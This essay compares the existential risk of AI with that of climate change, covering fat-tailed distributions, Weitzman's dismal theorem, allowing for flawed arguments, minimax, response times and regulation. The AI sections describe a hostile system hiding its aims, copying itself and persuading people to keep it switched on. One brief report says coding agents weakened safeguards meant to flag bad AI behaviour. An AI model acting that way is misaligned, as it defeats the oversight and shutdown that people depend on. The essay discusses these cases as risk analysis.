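Researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, and they know little about how people would fare on a much hotter planet. Some writers treat this uncertainty as a reason for more worry. Economists developed that argument to analyze climate change, but most of its steps also apply to AI, and an analyst who uses it for only one risk should explain why.

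### Fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution covers its most extreme outcomes. In a thin tail, probability falls very fast as outcomes get more extreme, while in a fat tail it falls slowly enough that extreme outcomes still matter.

Many curves, including the bell curve, fit a climate sensitivity with a median of 3°C and a 5% chance of being above 5°C, which is close to the IPCC's current assessment. The lognormal, in which the logarithm of the sensitivity follows a bell curve, stretches further on the hot side. A power law can have an even fatter tail. The one in this table applies above 5°C and divides the probability by 16 each time the temperature doubles.

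| Chance of a sensitivity above | Bell curve | Lognormal | Power law from 5°C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| 6°C | 1 in 150 | 1 in 80 | 1 in 40 |
| 8°C | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 130 |
| 10°C | 1 in 230 million | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 320 |

The bell curve puts about 0.002% of the probability above 8°C, and the lognormal puts about 0.08% there, roughly forty times as much. At 6°C the two differ only by a factor of two, so evidence about ordinary values does little to show which one to use for the extremes. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) writes that he knows of no data that would settle which kind of curve is right for future warming.

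AI has no equivalent of climate sensitivity, so nobody can estimate even the middle of a probability distribution for its outcomes. A fat-tail argument about AI therefore has to rest on the size of the possible harm.

### The dismal theorem

The Harvard economist Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, built what he called a "dismal theorem" on three main assumptions:

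- People don't know how widely future outcomes are spread, and have to estimate the spread from limited data. Even if outcomes follow a bell curve, averaging over all the spreads it might have produces a curve with a fat tail.
- Nothing known in advance limits the losses, so income could fall arbitrarily close to zero.
- An extra dollar becomes more valuable as people get poorer, without any upper limit.

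When the tail is fat enough, the value of an extra dollar grows faster than the probability shrinks as outcomes get worse. The expected value of having a little more income in the future is therefore infinite, which seems to imply that society should give up almost everything it has to prevent the disaster.

Pindyck, an economist at MIT, illustrates this with a simple model. Warming of T degrees cuts income to 1 ÷ (1 + T) of its normal level and raises the value of an extra dollar to (1 + T)² times normal. He compares a thin-tailed probability distribution for T with a fat-tailed one, each with about a 10% chance of more than 4.5°C. Under the thin-tailed distribution, the expected value of an extra dollar is 13 times normal. Under the fat-tailed one, it grows without limit as higher temperatures are included. It is 7.9 times normal counting only warming up to 10°C, 41 times up to 100°C, and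 198 times up to 1,000°C. The infinite result comes from temperatures the Earth could not reach.

Weitzman did not take infinity literally. He put a floor under income and tied it to a number, λ, for how much people would pay to avoid the end of civilisation. With a standard degree of risk aversion, his formulas imply that people should be willing to pay this share of their income to remove a probability p of destruction:

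share = λp ÷ (1 + λp)

For a 1 in 200 chance, a λ of 1,000 gives 83%, which is Weitzman's own example, and a λ of 100 gives 33%. He took 100 as a rough value for a single human life and thought the right figure for civilisation was presumably much higher, though nobody knows how much. The answer is now finite, but it depends on a guess about λ.

### What Nordhaus and Pindyck objected to

Both economists reject the assumption that a dollar could become infinitely valuable. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, imagines a killer asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. Under Weitzman's assumption, they should pay no matter how small the chance of a strike, even one in 10^1,000,000, but real societies accept tiny risks when prevention is ruinously expensive.

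A fat tail no longer always justifies more spending than a thin one once the value of a dollar is capped. If the value in Pindyck's model stops rising at 5°C of warming, its average is about 7.9 on the fat-tailed curve and 10.4 on the thin-tailed one, because the thin-tailed curve puts more probability on moderate warming. If the value keeps rising until 30°C, the averages are about 28 and 13 respectively. The shape of the tail therefore matters less than how much worse an already terrible outcome can get.

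Nordhaus, a Yale economist, also argues that the theorem holds only if the tail is very fat. In his simplified version, the expected value is infinite only if the coefficient economists use for people's aversion to risk is at least one more than the exponent of the power law. He settled on an exponent of about 3 after looking at falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The coefficient would therefore have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally find.

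This evidence is weaker than Nordhaus suggests. His own estimates of the exponent go as low as 2.3, which would require a coefficient of only 3.3, and Pindyck gives the usual range as 1.5 to 4. The data also come from individual countries that could trade with their neighbours or receive aid from them, so a collapse of the whole world economy might not follow the same curve.

Nordhaus also used 400,000 years of Antarctic ice cores to argue that climate sensitivity can't exceed about 12°C. Carbon dioxide warms the planet, but warming also releases carbon dioxide, so the correlation in the ice overstates how much warming carbon dioxide causes and gives an upper limit for it. Weitzman had already answered this kind of objection by arguing that a limit on temperature does not limit the harm, since nobody knows what 12°C would do to people.

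He was right about that, but his temperature figures have not held up. He assumed that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually bring a 5% chance of more than 10°C of warming and a 1% chance of more than 20°C, and called these numbers "wildly uncertain". He started from an average of the upper limits in 22 studies. Nordhaus pointed out that if the studies are even partly independent, their evidence should be combined before calculating an upper limit, because together they narrow the range more than one study can. The IPCC has since combined several kinds of evidence and arrived at a much narrower range.

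Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to his basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. His critics accept the most important of these, that an analysis can miss much of the danger if it leaves out extreme outcomes.

### Why the theorem cannot rank two dangers

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen other possible catastrophes to which his theorem might apply, and Nordhaus mentioned "robotic enslavement". But if the theorem applies to both AI and climate change, both expected losses are infinite and can't be used to rank the two risks. As in Pascal's wager, multiplying either probability by any positive factor would leave the expected loss infinite.

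The version with a finite λ ranks the two dangers by their probabilities if both would destroy the same thing. λ is then the same for both, so the danger with the larger p justifies the larger payment. With a λ of 1,000, Ord's 1 in 10 for AI would justify spending 99% of income, and his 1 in 1,000 for climate would justify 50%.

Those two payments also add up to 149% of income. Pindyck described this problem using twelve imaginary catastrophes, each worth 10% of world output to prevent if it were the only one. Preventing all twelve at that rate would take 120% of world output, which is impossible, so the amount worth spending on each has to fall as the list gets longer. Applying a fat-tail argument to climate change as if it were the only danger will therefore lead to spending too much on it, and the same is true of AI.

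Nordhaus adds that the theorem includes no policies. If an asteroid strike could be unimaginably bad but no available policy could stop the worst asteroids, the tail would dominate the expected loss without changing what anyone should do. This matters for AI because people disagree about whether any known safety work would help in the worst cases.

Weitzman did try to rank some dangers, on what he called "little more than raw intuition", by comparing how much people know about each. Natural selection has already tested countless combinations of genes, which makes a disaster from genetically modified crops less plausible, and astronomers know roughly how often large asteroids hit. There is no precedent for adding this much greenhouse gas this fast, so he judged climate change to be the greater worry. He did not make the comparison for computers, but it would probably have ranked AI above climate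 change, because natural selection has not tested superhuman machines and there are no past cases to count. However, this method ranks dangers by how little people know about them, and ranking by Lohn's Plausibility has the same problem.

### When doubt raises a risk and when it lowers it

Greater uncertainty can make a bad outcome more or less likely. Widening a symmetric distribution raises the chance of exceeding a threshold above its centre but lowers the chance of exceeding one below it.

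Suppose that warming follows a bell curve centred on 3°C. With a standard deviation of 1°C, the chance of passing 6°C is 0.13%. Doubling the standard deviation raises that chance to 6.7%, but lowers the chance of passing 2°C from 84% to 69%. Greater uncertainty about warming should therefore make people more worried about passing 6°C and somewhat less sure of passing 2°C.

Doubt about a probability has a similar effect. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that doubting an argument for an extremely low probability raises the estimate, because almost any other value would be higher. Doubting an argument for an extremely high probability lowers the estimate.

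A person who is 99% sure that AI will kill everyone should therefore become less pessimistic after learning how unreliable such arguments are, while someone who agrees with Thorstad's 1 in 5 million should become more worried. Doubt could raise or lower Ord's estimate of 1 in 10, but it mostly raises the climate estimates because nearly all of them are low.

### The charge of inconsistency

*Climate Endgame*, by Kemp and his co-authors, says climate damage involves deep uncertainty, meaning that people don't know the probabilities of different outcomes, the exact chain of cause and effect, or even the range of what could happen. The paper concludes that uncertainty "should motivate precaution and vigilance, not complacency".

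80,000 Hours reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about warming. Its climate profile expects unknowns "mostly to cancel out", since for each consideration that might increase warming there are others that might reduce it. This is partly why it guesses that the risk of direct extinction from climate change is less than 1 in 1,000,000.

The researcher Ben Garfinkel has described how uncertainty can keep an estimate of AI risk high. Someone who first hears about a possible danger to humanity might reasonably give it a 10% chance of ending in existential catastrophe by default. If that person could think about it clearly, they would have about a 90% chance of becoming less worried. Climate models, past temperature changes and evidence of how people cope with heat have helped people think clearly about warming. For AI, people have had to rely on loose analogies and abstract arguments, so they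 cannot rule out that a clearer view would make them far more worried.

Holding both positions looks like a double standard, because it treats ignorance as reassuring about the climate but worrying about AI. A critic can fairly ask why the unknowns about AI shouldn't cancel out too, since safe designs might be easier to build than expected, or systems might be less capable than they look.

Garfinkel thinks that the community's concern about AI might mostly reflect how hard the subject is to analyse. He does not claim that this difficulty makes AI dangerous, but he thinks the concern can still be rational. Suppose there is a 10% chance that clear thinking would reveal certain disaster and a 90% chance that it would reveal no danger. The right estimate today is 10%, even though further research would probably bring it down to zero. Someone can expect to become less worried later and still have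 good reason to worry now. Thorstad noticed the same pattern, which he called regression to the inscrutable, and took it as a reason to lower the estimate of AI risk.

The weak point is the starting probability. If people gave 10% to every danger that sounded plausible at first, twenty independent dangers would imply an 88% chance of at least one catastrophe. A list of plausible dangers can't justify so high a figure, so most of them should start much lower. Garfinkel starts from a low probability and expects arguments to raise it, but he has the impression that some people who worry about AI start near 50%. The difficulty of analysing the risk explains why their estimates remain far apart, but it can't show which starting probability was right.

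### What "cancelling out" can show

The claim that unknowns about the climate cancel out also has a weakness, because they can cancel out on average and still make an extreme outcome more likely.

Suppose again that warming follows a bell curve centred on 3°C with a standard deviation of 1°C, so that the chance of passing 6°C is 0.13%. Scientists then discover that they have missed a factor that is equally likely to add or subtract 2°C. The average is still 3°C, but the chance of passing 6°C is now about 8%, because half of the possibilities centre on 5°C. Warming severe enough to cause extinction would lie far above the centre of any reasonable climate forecast, so the size of the unknowns matters even if their average effect is zero.

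80,000 Hours relies here on the IPCC, which considered widening its range for climate sensitivity to allow for deep uncertainty. The IPCC decided against this because it combines several lines of evidence, which are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. That is a good reason to trust the range, but the range covers only how strongly the planet warms, not how crops, governments and armies would respond. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that sea level and rainfall are much more uncertain. It also acknowledges that the reasoning becomes less reliable if emissions go far beyond what the IPCC assumed, as they do in 80,000 Hours' own worst case.

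### Whether research has narrowed the climate risk enough

Defenders of treating the two risks differently reply that both may have started out equally uncertain, but scientists have since spent decades reducing the uncertainty about climate change. The standard would then be consistent, because an analyst would begin with the same allowance for ignorance in each case and reduce it as evidence came in.

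If the estimated probability of existential catastrophe from climate change had started at Garfinkel's 10%, lowering it to Ord's 1 in 1,000 would require evidence about 110 times as likely if warming won't cause one as if it will. Lowering it to 1 in 1,000,000 would require a factor of about 110,000.

The research on temperature might supply the smaller factor. Weitzman read the studies available in 2009 as giving about a 1 in 100 chance of a climate sensitivity above 10°C, before counting slow feedbacks. That chance is now about 1 in 19,000 on the lognormal curve in the table, a drop by a factor of 190, but 1 in 320 on the power law, a drop by a factor of only about 3. How much the narrower range has reduced the extreme risk therefore depends on the shape of the tail, which cannot be determined from the range alone.

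Temperature is also only one source of uncertainty. Weitzman described a chain from policies to emissions, greenhouse gas concentrations, global temperature, regional climates, damage and human welfare, with large uncertainties at every link. Scientists have made most of their progress on the links up to global temperature, and even a precise estimate of climate sensitivity would leave the later links poorly understood.

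The reply justifies treating a runaway climate response as much less likely than people once feared, but it does not justify a figure as low as 1 in 1,000,000 for everything that could follow from extreme heat. The charge of inconsistency is therefore sound against that figure but weak against Ord, whose estimate of 1 in 1,000 is mostly an allowance for ignorance.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

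*Probing the Improbable* offers a way to make this allowance explicit. When a report says that a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in a billion, it gives the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord and his co-authors write the full probability as

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means the argument is sound. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the possibility of a flaw alone adds 1 in a million to the probability of catastrophe. The true probability is then about a thousand times the one in the report.

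An argument can fail because of its theory, its model or its arithmetic. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it from within. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy, so they expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. To illustrate arithmetic errors, Ord and colleagues cite hospital studies in which 1 to 2% of drug doses were wrong, and an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if every paper were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals.

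The formula can be applied to both risks. The starting figures come from 80,000 Hours, Ord and Thorstad, although Ord's figure includes some outcomes that people survive. The values for doubt are invented, and the last column is calculated from the other columns.

| Danger and starting figure | Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
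| Climate, from 80,000 Hours | 1 in 1,000,000 | 5% | 1% | About 1 in 2,000 |
| AI, from Ord | 10% | 50% | 1% | 5.5% |
| AI, from Thorstad | 1 in 5,000,000 | 10% | 1% | About 1 in 1,000 |

The allowance for error multiplies the climate figure by 500 and Thorstad's AI figure by 5,000, but nearly halves Ord's. In the climate and Thorstad rows, halving or doubling the starting figure would barely change the result, but doubling the chance of a flaw would double it.

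For climate change to rank first, the doubt about its argument has to be large enough to overtake AI:

| Risk of extinction if the climate argument is flawed | Doubt needed to overtake AI at 5.5% | Doubt needed to overtake AI at 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Impossible | 10% |
| 10% | 55% | 1% |
| 50% | 11% | 0.2% |

A reader who starts from Ord's AI figure could rank climate change first in two ways. They could think the reassuring argument about the climate is more likely wrong than right, with a 10% chance of extinction if it is wrong. Or they could give the argument only an 11% chance of being wrong, but a 50% chance of extinction if it is. Both views seem far too pessimistic. A reader who starts from Thorstad's figure needs much less pessimism. With a 1% risk in each case, climate change ranks above AI as soon as the reassuring argument about the climate is more doubtful than the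 argument that AI is safe.

Ord and colleagues say that the risk given a flaw is the hardest term to estimate. Their main example is the Large Hadron Collider, a particle collider near Geneva that some people feared might destroy the Earth. They thought it would be too bold to put the risk given a flaw below 0.15% without a substantive argument. But a flaw in a safety argument doesn't have to conceal a danger. Physicists had earlier argued that another collider, at Brookhaven in the United States, was very unlikely to destroy the Earth. It ran for five years before two researchers noticed a serious gap in the reasoning, which treated the Earth's survival so far as stronger evidence than it was. When they repaired the argument, the estimated risk was lower than before.

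The climate argument is also stronger for having several parts, because independent arguments would all have to fail together. The evidence on climate sensitivity comes from the physics of feedbacks, the historical record and the distant past, which are largely independent. The arguments that people would survive the heat, the rising seas and the loss of farmland are less independent, since they all assume that enough survivors could move, build and organise. Thorstad's case against AI catastrophe has a similar problem if each of his objections depends on future systems resembling present ones.

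Even so, 80,000 Hours' figure leaves very little room for error. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, the risk given a flaw must be below 1 in 1,000 to keep the total below 1 in 1,000,000. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 100, that risk must be below 1 in 10,000. Ord's figure of 1 in 1,000 is easier to defend, since a 10% chance of a flaw and a 1% risk given one would produce it.

One objection to this method is that it might forbid every action, because nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. Warming and AI both have mechanisms that serious people find plausible, so neither can be dismissed this way. The answer also limits Garfinkel's argument, because the fact that nobody understands a danger isn't enough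 to justify a starting estimate of 10%.

### Expected value and minimax

All of these calculations weigh outcomes by their probability. For problems with deep uncertainty, *Climate Endgame* recommends considering the minimax criterion, which ranks policies by their worst outcomes and needs no probabilities.

Suppose the world can fund only one of two programmes. One would remove a 1 in 100 risk that AI kills everyone, and the other would remove a 1 in 10,000 risk that climate change does. With 8 billion people alive, the AI programme would save 80 million lives in expectation, 100 times as many as the 800,000 saved by the climate programme.

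Under minimax, which compares options only by their worst outcomes, the AI and climate programmes tie. The worst outcome of each is human extinction, caused by climate change if the world chooses the AI programme and by AI if it chooses the climate programme. Because minimax ignores probability, they would still tie if either risk were 1 in a trillion.

A small change to the worst cases breaks the tie, because minimax favours the programme that addresses whichever risk is given the deadlier worst case. Suppose the worst warming would leave 80 million survivors and the worst AI system would leave none. Minimax then favours the AI programme at any probability above zero. If instead the worst AI system would keep humans alive under its control and the worst warming would leave no survivors, minimax favours the climate programme, again at any probability above zero.

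The minimax rule is more useful for choosing between policies on a single danger. Kemp and his co-authors discuss spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. This might make the typical outcome better than the warming it offsets, but if something interrupted the spraying, the planet would heat up abruptly, which could be worse than the original problem. A policymaker maximizing expected value might still choose the scheme, depending on the odds of an interruption. A policymaker using minimax would reject it if an interruption really were the worst case, and would then be giving up one of the fastest ways to reduce warming as a precaution against warming.

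## How fast each catastrophe would arrive and how much time there is to respond

Defenders of Ord's ranking often add that warming is slow, whereas an AI system might take control quickly. Speed matters because it affects whether people can respond effectively after a clear warning and before the loss becomes irreversible. It doesn't make a danger worse by itself. A week's notice of a flood is enough for a town that can raise its levee in a day, but ten years' notice is too little if the work takes twenty.

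The time available to respond ends when nobody can prevent the loss any longer, which may be long before anyone dies. The time needed depends on what would count as an effective response. For example, ending the world's emissions takes far longer than installing air conditioning in one city.

Speed can explain only part of the hundredfold gap between Ord's two figures. Suppose two dangers are equally likely to develop and equally deadly if nobody stops them. If people act too late against the slow one half the time and against the fast one every time, the fast one is only twice as likely to end in catastrophe. Speed could account for a factor of 100 only if people acted in time against the slow danger in at least 99 cases out of 100.

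### Time to adapt to warming

80,000 Hours argues that people would survive extreme warming, partly because it would happen slowly. Even if the clouds over the ocean broke up, the planet would take decades to warm by 13°C, and the sea would take centuries to finish rising. As a precedent for coping with rising seas, 80,000 Hours cites Tokyo, parts of which sank by about 40 millimetres a year, a rate it says is similar to the IPCC's worst projections for sea-level rise.

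The comparison with Tokyo roughly holds. Two metres of sea-level rise by 2100 would average about 27 millimetres a year from now, and fifteen metres by 2300 would average about 55. But Tokyo sank because people pumped out groundwater, and it largely stopped sinking once the authorities restricted the pumping. Nobody can stop a rising sea that way, and a wall against fifteen metres of water is a much bigger project than one against four.

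The strongest part of the adaptation argument is that adapting doesn't require a treaty. A city can build a sea wall whatever other countries do, and humanity survives even if only some communities adapt in time. A response that took a few decades could therefore still come early enough to prevent extinction. But this doesn't help a country that can't afford the wall. 80,000 Hours cites an IPCC projection that flood adaptation would cost over 1% of GDP at 4 to 5°C of warming, but that figure is an average, and the burden would vary widely between countries.

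### When climate damage becomes permanent

Preventing climate damage takes much longer than adapting to it, and a late start has lasting effects. The IPCC's 2013 report estimated that 15 to 40% of the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the air for more than a thousand years. If emissions fell to zero, temperatures would roughly level off but would not return to their old level for centuries. Lowering the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air by 100 parts per million would mean removing at least 780 billion tonnes of it, about twenty years of fossil emissions at today's rate.

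A tipping point can make the first interval shorter than it looks, because the planet may pass one well before anyone feels the effects. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and his co-authors worry about a "tipping cascade", in which passing one threshold makes passing another more likely. They note that climate models often leave out feedbacks such as thawing permafrost and dying forests.

The Atlantic overturning circulation is the best-studied case. Warm, salty surface water flows north, cools, sinks and returns south at depth, carrying heat towards north-western Europe. Warming and fresh meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. Two studies from 2025 seem at first to disagree about whether the circulation could collapse:

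- Baker and colleagues, in *Continued Atlantic overturning circulation even under climate extremes*, looked at 34 climate models under extreme greenhouse gas levels and large additions of fresh water. The circulation weakened but never stopped completely, because winds over the Southern Ocean kept drawing deep water up. They judged a collapse this century unlikely.
- Drijfhout and colleagues, in *Shutdown of northern Atlantic overturning after 2100*, used model runs that continue for centuries past 2100. The deep northern part of the circulation shut down in every model under high emissions, and in some under intermediate or low emissions. The heat the ocean released north of 45°N fell to less than a fifth of today's level.

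The disagreement is partly about what counts as a collapse, since a weak, shallow remnant of the circulation survives in the second study too. In the runs that ended in a shutdown, the sinking of surface water failed around the middle of this century, decades before the shutdown. Observations show that the mixing that accompanies this sinking has declined over the past five to ten years, but Drijfhout and colleagues say this could be natural variation. Instruments have measured the circulation continuously only since 2004. People could therefore make a shutdown unavoidable while scientists still disagree about whether it has begun.

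A shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation would be a disaster for Europe and would shift rainfall in the tropics, but no one has shown how it would kill everyone. The risk of a shutdown is stronger evidence that climate warnings can come too late than that climate change could cause extinction.

Kemp and his co-authors suggest speeding up the response with a "tail risk treaty", whose stronger commitments would take effect automatically when early-warning signs appeared. Governments would negotiate it before the emergency, but it would work only if the signs were clear enough to trigger it. Reflecting sunlight would lower temperatures much faster than cutting emissions. Particles from the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the planet by about half a degree within roughly a year. Reflecting sunlight would not remove carbon dioxide, though, and the cooling might come too late to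 restart an ocean current.

### Sudden loss of control to AI

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In a decisive catastrophe, a superintelligent system abruptly kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. In an accumulative one, smaller disruptions weaken society over years until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

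According to Rendall and colleagues, people could stop a hostile AI system only before it became superintelligent. After that, it could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it switched on. Experts disagree about whether developers would detect its real aims in time. If it hid them well enough, the clear warning would come too late for any response to work.

Warnings could also cause trouble. Rendall and colleagues describe a stand-off in which people fear that an AI system will soon gain the upper hand, the system expects them to shut it down, and each side has a reason to strike first. A long run of good behaviour could be dangerous too, because it might make governments and companies complacent.

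Those who rank AI risk higher cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts. More than half of those asked gave at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of machines outperforming people at most tasks. At that speed, the four years between the climate warnings of 1988 and the treaty of 1992 would contain forty years' worth of technical change. Sceptics reply that even a brilliant invention must go through procurement and production before it changes much. That delay could give people time to respond if the dangerous step needs factories and not just software.

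### Gradual loss of influence

Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative kind with a scenario set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, criminals break into household devices, governments watch everyone, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Society might cope with any one of these, but together they leave it unable to withstand the next shock. She compares the process to greenhouse gas emissions, each of which seems minor on its own.

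As with a climate collapse, anyone who expects this one to be permanent needs a reason to think survivors wouldn't rebuild.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose influence over companies and governments even if no AI system seeks power. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people to work, spend and pay taxes. Labour has earned about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If machines did the work more cheaply, companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that didn't, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

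At first people might lose influence while growing richer, so the economy would look healthy. Later they might be unable to afford land and energy that AI systems could use more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in extinction. They also expect people to notice and still fail to stop it, because companies that profited from replacing workers could use the money to influence politics and culture. They write that nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing it.

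On this account, people could have decades of warning, but each year they wait leaves them with less power to act, so a response would take longer. A long warning is therefore much less useful than it seems.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People organise, strike, vote and pass laws, and he expects serious conflict over AI well before it could take over their institutions. The expectation of very advanced AI might itself set off an upheaval, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. He is right that the scenarios should include resistance, but resistance does not always succeed. Decades of climate campaigning have not made global emissions fall.

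If the gradual version is right, much of the contrast with climate change disappears. In both cases the harm builds up from choices that each benefit whoever makes them, and there is no single moment when everyone sees the danger. An analyst who scores climate risk low because people would have time to adapt should make some allowance for adaptation to AI too. That allowance should be smaller if Kulveit and colleagues are right that AI would gradually erode people's ability to make collective decisions, since a city facing a rising sea can still decide to build a wall.

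### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

A sudden AI catastrophe becomes much more plausible if AI systems can do the research that improves AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) think the resulting feedback loop could produce vastly superhuman systems within months or a few years. They cite independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

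AI systems are improving quickly. The research group METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it in half of its attempts. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), that length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours by early 2026, doubling every four or five months.

OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, that its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the increase doesn't measure ability alone.

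If agents did half of all research work instantly, the other half would take as long as before, so research would go only twice as fast. A tenfold increase would require them to do 90% of the work instantly. A 46% success rate wouldn't nearly double the speed of research, because OpenAI's figure covers only the tasks that people chose to delegate, and someone has to find and repair the failures.

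Epoch AI tested two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, on something closer to a whole research project (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that neither had seen. After an adjustment for running time, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older techniques, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score. Newer models that already knew the human method still couldn't fully match it.

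The two results are compatible because OpenAI counted bounded tasks that a researcher had already defined, whereas Epoch's models had to find the idea themselves. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, which draws on two case studies, similarly argues that agents make progress where success is easy to check, and that in much research it isn't. So AI is speeding up AI research, but people still direct it. Owen and Bye add that progress has been "exceptionally fast", so a failure in October 2026 is weak evidence about 2028.

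Even full automation would not guarantee an explosion. Improvements might get harder to find as fast as the researchers got better. Suppose the first doubling of ability after automation takes a year:

| How long each later doubling takes | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 30% less than the one before | About 3 years |
| The same | 10 years |
| 20% more than the one before | About 26 years |

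These rates are invented, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth. Governments would have anywhere from a few years to a generation to respond, depending on modest differences between the rates.

The quality of the warning matters as well. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag bad behaviour by AI. Safeguards that can be weakened by the systems they monitor may not give much warning.

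### How quickly governments have acted

In 1988 a conference in Toronto warned that the effects of climate change could be "second only to a global nuclear war". It called for a 20% cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but emissions rose by about a third. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

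| Step | Climate, from 1988 | AI, from 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First treaty or dedicated law in force | 1994, after 6 years | August 2024 in the European Union, after just over 1 year |
| First binding limits on the cause | 2005, after 17 years, for some rich countries | None |
| Global decline in the cause | None after 38 years | None |

Countries signed the United Nations climate convention in 1992, and the Kyoto Protocol followed. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. California's AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens that deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois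 will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

Legislators have therefore moved faster on AI than they did on climate, but a state or regional law is easier to pass than a treaty among nearly all the world's governments. Like the 1992 convention, the AI laws mainly make the danger easier to monitor, and none of them caps how capable a system may become.

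Companies can act sooner than legislators. By a rough count reported in EconoTimes, OpenAI's researchers put 77% more work into safety and alignment in September than in January, partly because of the Hugging Face incident in July. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). But a company that slows down alone mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.

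Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone paused AI development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both the United States and China might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Acting alone achieves more on climate, because a country that burns less coal reduces warming a little even if no other country does.

A proposed international agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor those above 10²². Enforcement looks feasible because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive chips from a small number of suppliers. In this respect AI is more like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer than like fossil fuels, which nearly every business burns. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985, and governments agreed to limit the chemicals in 1987. But manufacturers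 could develop substitutes for those chemicals, while a company that gives up superintelligence has no equivalent product to sell.

Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work if it were in force today, but admit that the political will doesn't exist. They also warn that it gets harder to enforce as chips spread and training becomes more efficient. If governments took as long to limit AI as they took to limit emissions, the first binding limits would arrive in 2040, well after the dates those experts give for automated AI research. If automation takes until the 2050s, the limits would come in time, though the first limits on emissions did not stop global emissions from rising.

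## What early climate warnings teach about judging AI warnings

Some critics dismiss AI catastrophe because nobody has seen one. A common reply is that nobody had seen global warming either when scientists first predicted it, so waiting for visible harm would have meant dismissing a true warning for most of a century. The reply is correct about climate, but how much it supports warnings about AI depends on which stage of climate science AI research now resembles, because scientists had far better evidence for warming in 1979 than in 1896.

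### What scientists knew at each date

In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius, in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air*, made the first calculation of how much carbon dioxide adds to the greenhouse effect. He estimated that doubling the gas would warm the planet by about 5°C, according to History of Information's *Arrhenius First Quantifies the Impact of Carbon Dioxide on the Greenhouse Effect*. That is higher than the modern figure, but by less than a factor of two. Researchers then were mostly trying to explain the ice ages, and other scientists dismissed his idea about industrial warming as faulty, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026). His idea was one of many speculations about what changes the climate, and not the most plausible, according to Scientific American's *The Discovery of Global Warming*, an excerpt from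 a history of the subject.

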